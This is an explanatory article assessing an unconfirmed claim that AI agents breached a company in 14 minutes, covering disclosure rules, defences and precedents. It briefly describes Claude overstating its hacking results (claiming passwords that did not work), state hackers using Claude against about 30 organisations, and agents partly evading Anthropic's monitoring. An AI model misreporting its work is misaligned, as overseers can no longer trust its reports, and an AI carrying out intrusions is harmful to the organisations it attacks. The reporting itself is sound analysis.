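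The difference matters at Microsoft's scale. Its software isolated 120,000 user accounts in six months, according to Cyber Security News. At the lower threshold, up to 1,200 of those could have been mistakes, and at the higher one, about 12. A company would need a count of actual mistakes to weigh the harm, and neither threshold provides one. Cyber Security News also repeats a claim that Microsoft's platform reduced the likelihood of successful encryption by 300%, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

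Under certain conditions, an intruder could also exploit Microsoft's automation to disable all of a company's user accounts, according to a SANS Institute paper cited in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft still recommends leaving automatic disruption on and adjusting it for different groups of devices, according to daily.dev's summary of the article.

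That seems right for most companies, because an administrator can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but restoring an encrypted network may take weeks. A hospital or a factory has more to lose from a mistaken shutdown and would need narrower rules. LMG Security, a consulting firm, advises companies to decide in advance who may authorise automated containment, because there will be no time for a meeting during an attack.

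### Whether defenders need AI as well

Binary Defense and many of its competitors argue that only AI can keep up with AI. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, disagrees. Some alerts, such as those for software that steals stored passwords, are rarely false, so he argues that a simple rule should isolate the machine and lock the account as soon as one appears. Most security software can already do this without generative AI.

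Hutchins also calculates that a leading AI model would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process his essay if it were attack data. This probably overstates the delay, because the calculation uses how fast models write, and they read much faster. His better argument is that a faster analyst of any kind is little use to a company that then waits for approval to disconnect a machine.

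He is less convincing on how rare AI attacks are. In an essay published on 3 September 2026, two days after the main wave of the PaperCut campaign began, he called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare". He also cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated company network in only three of ten attempts. But the test was a demanding 32-step exercise, and stronger models have appeared since.

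The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* also objects that Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout-time figures but dismisses its report of an 89% rise in attacks by criminals using AI, although both come from the same company's data. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect his practical advice, which flyingpenguin agrees with. The AI Security Institute agrees too, having concluded from its test that companies should install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs.

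### Defences that would still work in 14 minutes

Some defences work without anyone having to react. A properly enforced login check blocks an attacker immediately, however fast the attack, and is also the most direct fix for the flaw Kennedy described.

Similar gaps are common. In its annual survey of ransomware victims, Sophos (2026) attributes the damage at companies that had multi-factor authentication to gaps in coverage. In a separate review of 661 cases, Sophos found that multi-factor authentication was missing where it was needed in 59%.

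If the attackers get in, limited account rights reduce what they can reach. An employee who works only on invoices doesn't need to open engineering files or install software on a server, so the account shouldn't allow it, even for a thief with the password. This protection works however fast the attackers move, but only if the stolen account is an ordinary one. MalwareTech therefore advises administrators never to use their most powerful accounts to log in to employees' computers, where an intruder could steal the credentials.

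Separate networks also limit the damage. When attackers hit Fairlife, a dairy company owned by Coca-Cola, its Canadian plants kept running because they were not on the US network, according to the podcast notes on Podserve.fm. Mandiant advises companies to isolate the systems that run many virtual servers on one physical machine and to give them separate administrator accounts, because an attacker who encrypts their shared storage can lock all of those servers at once. If Kennedy's client ran its servers this way without such protection, attackers could have encrypted everything within minutes much more easily.

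Backups strongly affect how bad the weeks after an attack are, though they can't stop the attack itself. Ransomware groups look for ordinary backups and delete them, and an agent that reached a connected backup could delete it well within 14 minutes. Mandiant recommends keeping copies of the most critical systems offline or in storage that nobody can alter. It also recommends a separate recovery environment, where staff can clean and check systems before reconnecting them, because restoring an infected system lets the attacker back in.

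With such copies, Kennedy's client could have rebuilt its file system even though the breach went unnoticed for four and a half hours, but the thieves would still have had its data.

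## What evidence could confirm or refute the account

By early December 2026, nobody except Kennedy had publicly confirmed any part of the breach. The news made headlines the next day, as Erin Burnett had expected, but they were about her interview. No later report has named the company. TrustedSec has published no account of the case, and nobody has publicly matched it to a victim's statement or a ransomware group's claim.

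Two weeks of silence after such a dramatic attack is more or less suspicious depending on whether the company had to tell anyone, and by when.

### The rule for listed companies

Companies listed on the US stock market have the shortest deadline for telling the public about a cyberattack. A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires them to disclose an attack if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They have four business days to file a form called an 8-K describing the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

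The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when the attack happens or is discovered. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". The discovery, decision and filing can still be days or weeks apart, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data provider sec-api.io.

Suppose Kennedy's client is a listed company and judged the breach material on Friday 20 November, the day after the interview. It would have had to file by Friday 27 November, the fourth business day after that decision, because Thursday was Thanksgiving.

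If the company had instead spent two weeks assessing the damage and decided on Friday 4 December, its deadline would be Thursday 10 December. A listed victim could therefore have stayed silent into early December without breaking the rule, provided it had a good reason for taking so long. A business that has lost its whole file system can't easily claim to be unsure whether investors would care. If the attackers encrypted only one shared store and the company had good backups, a longer assessment would be easier to defend.

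The SEC can also allow a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but this rarely happens.

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule in May 2025, arguing that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting requirements, according to LexBlog. The same five wrote again on 10 April 2026, asking the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly, as Gharia (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The rule was therefore still in force that spring, and the dates in the example depend on the SEC not having changed it by November.

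Foreign companies listed in the United States have similar duties, according to Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin*. The full title of the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* shows that the associations want those duties removed too.

### What a filing would reveal

An SEC filing might do little to confirm or refute Kennedy's account, because companies don't have to state on the form whether the attackers used AI or how many minutes they took. If a company reported ransomware, stolen data and an outage in mid-November, its filing would fit his account, but it would also fit many other attacks, since ransomware groups claim hundreds of victims a month. To link the filing to Kennedy, a reader would need another clue, such as the company naming TrustedSec as its investigator.

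If a company files before it knows everything the rule requires it to disclose, it must amend the filing within four business days of learning the missing information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*. It might first report only that intruders disrupted some systems, and later amend the filing to add what they stole.

Companies can also report attacks that they don't consider material. Greenberg Traurig found that they increasingly do so under the same form's Item 8.01, which covers other events. Anyone who searches only Item 1.05, where companies report material incidents, could miss Kennedy's client.

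### State, sector and federal rules

Most American companies are private, so the SEC's rule doesn't apply to them. A private company may still have to notify people whose personal data the attackers took, because every US state has a breach-notification law. These laws typically cover a person's name together with something like a Social Security number or bank details. Kennedy has not said what kind of data his client lost. If the attackers took only contracts and engineering drawings, the company might not have to disclose the breach publicly.

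The deadlines vary by state and industry. Those in the table are based on the assumption that the client noticed the breach on 19 November, the latest date that fits Kennedy's appearance that evening. If the client noticed it sooner, the deadlines would be earlier.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Listed companies, after a material incident | 27 November, if the company judged it material on 20 November | Yes |
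| California's breach law | Businesses that lost certain personal data about Californians | 19 December, to notify the people affected | Yes, if the notice goes to more than 500 Californians |
| Federal health privacy rules | Hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations that lost medical data | 18 January 2027 | Yes, if the breach affects 500 or more people |
| Federal banking regulators' rule | Banks, after a serious disruption | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred | No |

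California introduced its 30-day limit in January 2026. The law allows extra time if police ask for it, or if the company needs longer to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. After sending the notice, the company has another 15 days to give the state's attorney general a copy, so a notice that met every deadline might not become public until January.

Companies usually keep these notices short. They tell people what kind of information the thieves took and what to do about it, and they have little reason to mention AI agents.

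The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a 2022 federal law covering sectors such as energy, transport and water. It will require companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Those duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and rescheduled it for May 2026.

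The progress of the CIRCIA rule matters little for checking Kennedy's claim, because CIRCIA keeps individual reports confidential and CISA publishes only anonymised findings from them. The government could already know a great deal about the breach without the public learning of it.

### Claims by the attackers

The attackers could also expose the company themselves. Many ransomware groups run leak sites, where they name victims who refuse to pay and publish samples of the stolen files. In 2023 one group, AlphV, even complained to the SEC that a victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

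A sample of recent internal documents would be good evidence that a theft took place. The criminals' description of how they did it would be much weaker evidence, because they exaggerate to frighten victims and attract partners. A group that claimed to have used thirty types of AI agents might be repeating what it heard in the interview.

If the company paid, the attackers would probably keep its name off their site. Kennedy did not mention a ransom demand, so the absence of a known leak could mean that the company paid, that negotiations are continuing, or that nobody has connected an existing leak to his account.

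### How much the silence should count

If no victim publicly confirms the breach, that is slight evidence against Kennedy's account, because a breach that never happened has no victim to confirm it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often real breaches of this kind become public quickly and in enough detail for someone to recognise them.

Suppose, as a guess, that one in ten such breaches comes to light within two weeks. The chance of hearing nothing in that time would then be 90% if the account is true and 100% if it is false. Someone who initially gave the account a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 47% after two weeks of silence. Even if half of such breaches came to light within two weeks, the estimate would fall only to about 33%.

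Most of the deadlines in the table will have passed by February, so a continued lack of disclosures will then be slightly stronger evidence against the account. It will still be almost no evidence against a breach at a private company that lost no personal data.

The lack of confirmation doesn't support Kennedy's account either. A true account might remain unconfirmed because of client confidentiality, but an invented account of a confidential client would also go unconfirmed.

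### Which evidence would count most

The company's confirmation would be the strongest evidence likely to emerge. Its staff know whether and when their systems failed, and they would have little reason to make up something embarrassing.

Hugging Face made such an admission in July 2026, when it disclosed that AI agents had spent days working through its production systems, according to KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026). Outsiders could then argue about the details without wondering whether the breach had happened.

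A statement from Kennedy's client might independently confirm only the outage. The company would know about that at first hand, but it would probably have learned about the agents and the 14 minutes from the investigators it hired. If it only repeated what TrustedSec had told it, the most disputed parts of the claim would still come from the same source.

A technical report would be the next best evidence overall, and it could be better evidence of AI's role. Log extracts with exact times would show when the claimed 14 minutes began and ended, and how the attacker reacted to errors.

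Client confidentiality need not prevent such a report, since Cruz and colleagues published theirs on the ten-hour intrusion without naming the victim. But there may be legal obstacles. American companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, partly to keep the findings out of later lawsuits, and those lawyers are unlikely to welcome publication.

TrustedSec would also choose which evidence to show. Sysdig's report on JADEPUFFER has the same limitation, since no outsider has confirmed that attack. Still, critics can dispute specific claims in a detailed report, and other firms can compare it with their own cases.

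A second investigator, perhaps appointed by the company's insurer, could solve the problem of selection by examining the original records. If that firm published its evidence, the evidence would be stronger than anything TrustedSec could publish alone. But the firm is more likely to issue a brief statement agreeing with Kennedy, which outsiders would have to take on trust. A second investigator therefore ranks below a technical report.

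Law enforcement comes last mainly because it is slow. The FBI rarely discusses individual victims, and criminal charges can take years. But police can seize an attacker's servers and obtain records from AI companies, which private investigators usually can't do. An indictment that quoted the attacker's instructions to the agents would be better evidence of AI involvement than anything in the victim's logs.

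### What could refute the account

The account is hard to disprove because the company is unnamed. If one business denied that it was the victim, that would not rule out any other. For now, only people with access to the evidence could refute the account, and most of them work for Kennedy or his client.

New evidence is more likely to correct part of the account than to overturn it. If the logs showed that the attackers had been using the stolen passwords for days, the 14 minutes would cover only the last stage of a longer intrusion. A script written in advance that contained every step would refute the claim that the agents made decisions, and messages in which a person approved each step would weaken it.

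The company would still have suffered a serious breach in all of those cases. Showing that there was no breach would require much more evidence, such as testimony from TrustedSec's staff that the case never existed.

Kennedy could make his account easier to test without identifying anyone. He could say whether the 14 minutes came from logs or from an estimate, and whether his team recovered anything the agents wrote. He could also say whether the figures he gave on television have changed. If several weeks of investigation had not changed them, they would be more credible than when he gave them.

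### The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI

Four earlier claims about AI and hacking show how much the assessment of a claim can change once outsiders have something to examine. The claim that fared worst came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk. They examined more than 2,800 ransomware attacks and concluded that about 80% had used AI.

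Security researchers harshly criticized the paper that autumn. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, objected that it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI. It also included Emotet, malware that existed years before generative AI. Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper too. MIT removed it from its website and said the authors were updating it in response to reviews.

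The university's name had given the figure more authority than the method justified. Critics could show this because the authors had listed the groups they counted, and people who had investigated those groups knew how they worked. Critics can't check Kennedy's thirty types of agents in the same way because he has not said how his team counted them, but that doesn't make his figure more reliable.

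Some of the paper's authors also had a commercial interest similar to Kennedy's, as they worked for a company that would benefit if customers believed the result. The critics did not need to cite this interest because the errors were visible in the paper itself.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an AI model to write parts of its own code while it ran. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

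About a week later, ESET learned that researchers at New York University had built it as an academic prototype and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. No criminal had used it against anyone.

ESET's analysis of PromptLock was sound. ESET also said from the start that it had seen no sign of the program being used in real attacks and that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept. Many headlines left this out, so readers could easily have concluded that criminals were already using AI-powered ransomware.

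ESET had the whole program, which is more than most investigators recover, and could describe how it behaved. But ESET could not determine from the file alone who had written the program or why. Similarly, if Kennedy's team recovered the agents' code, they could establish what the agents did, but perhaps not who sent them.

A harmless prototype can't explain Kennedy's case, because he described a client whose data had been stolen and whose files had been encrypted. The two stories are more alike in how they spread. Both began with a specialist describing something new, and as people repeated the stories, they dropped the qualifications first.

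### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's report of November 2025 is a harder case because its main claim may well be right, but outsiders could check little of it. The company said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, people stepped in only for a few important decisions, and the attackers succeeded against a small number of their targets.

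Anthropic had evidence that TrustedSec probably lacks, because the attackers had used its service and it could read their instructions and the model's responses.

However, the company did not publish those records or name any victims. Critics including Beaumont complained that it had also left out indicators of compromise, the technical details, such as network addresses, that security firms and other organisations need to look for traces of the campaign in their own data. Some critics also suspected that the report was marketing, because describing Claude's dangerous abilities also showed how capable it was.

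Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else did. The PaperCut campaign and other attacks by agents in 2026 have weakened that objection. They make Anthropic's account more believable, but they don't replace the missing evidence about the 2025 campaign.

Anthropic also had to correct a figure about speed. Its first announcement said the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first figure could have been hundreds of times too high, even though Anthropic ran the model and presumably had exact records. Kennedy gave his figure on live television, in the middle of an investigation.

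In its report, Anthropic said that Claude had often overstated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. This made the story less dramatic, and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing it. Kennedy's account contains nothing similar. In his telling, the agents made no mistakes, though he may not have had time to mention any in a short interview.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

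A year later, in October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's own business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems and report what they find, so this was not a crime.

According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents got in through ordinary third-party business software. Chowdhary reported that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

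Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s original story, has the fullest list of what Anthropic conceded. Cathedral had reached some business contact details for customers and partners, along with basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the models themselves. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed it had fixed the problem, and informed federal officials.

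Cathedral gained from making the breach sound serious, and Anthropic gained from making it sound minor, so the facts both companies agreed on are especially reliable.

In its reported statements, Anthropic confirmed the access described in the headlines, but not the 12 hours or how much the agents had done without human help. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure excludes those failed attempts. Kennedy's 14 minutes could also exclude earlier failures.

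The companies also disagreed about detection. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This implies that the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

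Cathedral's central claim held up, even though its commercial interest was at least as strong as Kennedy's. Investors had valued the company at $1.4 billion within months of its founding, Tangermann reported, and at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. A well-known target would be excellent publicity.

The *Washington Post* also obtained the draft report and asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review it. Nobody is known to have done the same with Kennedy's account. Stamos concluded the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside software connected to a company's systems is a difficult risk for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed it better, according to 凤凰网.

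Kennedy could agree to a similar review if his client allowed it. TrustedSec would show its timeline and some of the logs to a news organisation and an expert chosen by that organisation, and both would promise not to name the client. The expert could check when the 14 minutes began and ended and how the team had counted the agents. Readers would still have to trust the expert, but they would no longer be relying on Kennedy's word alone.
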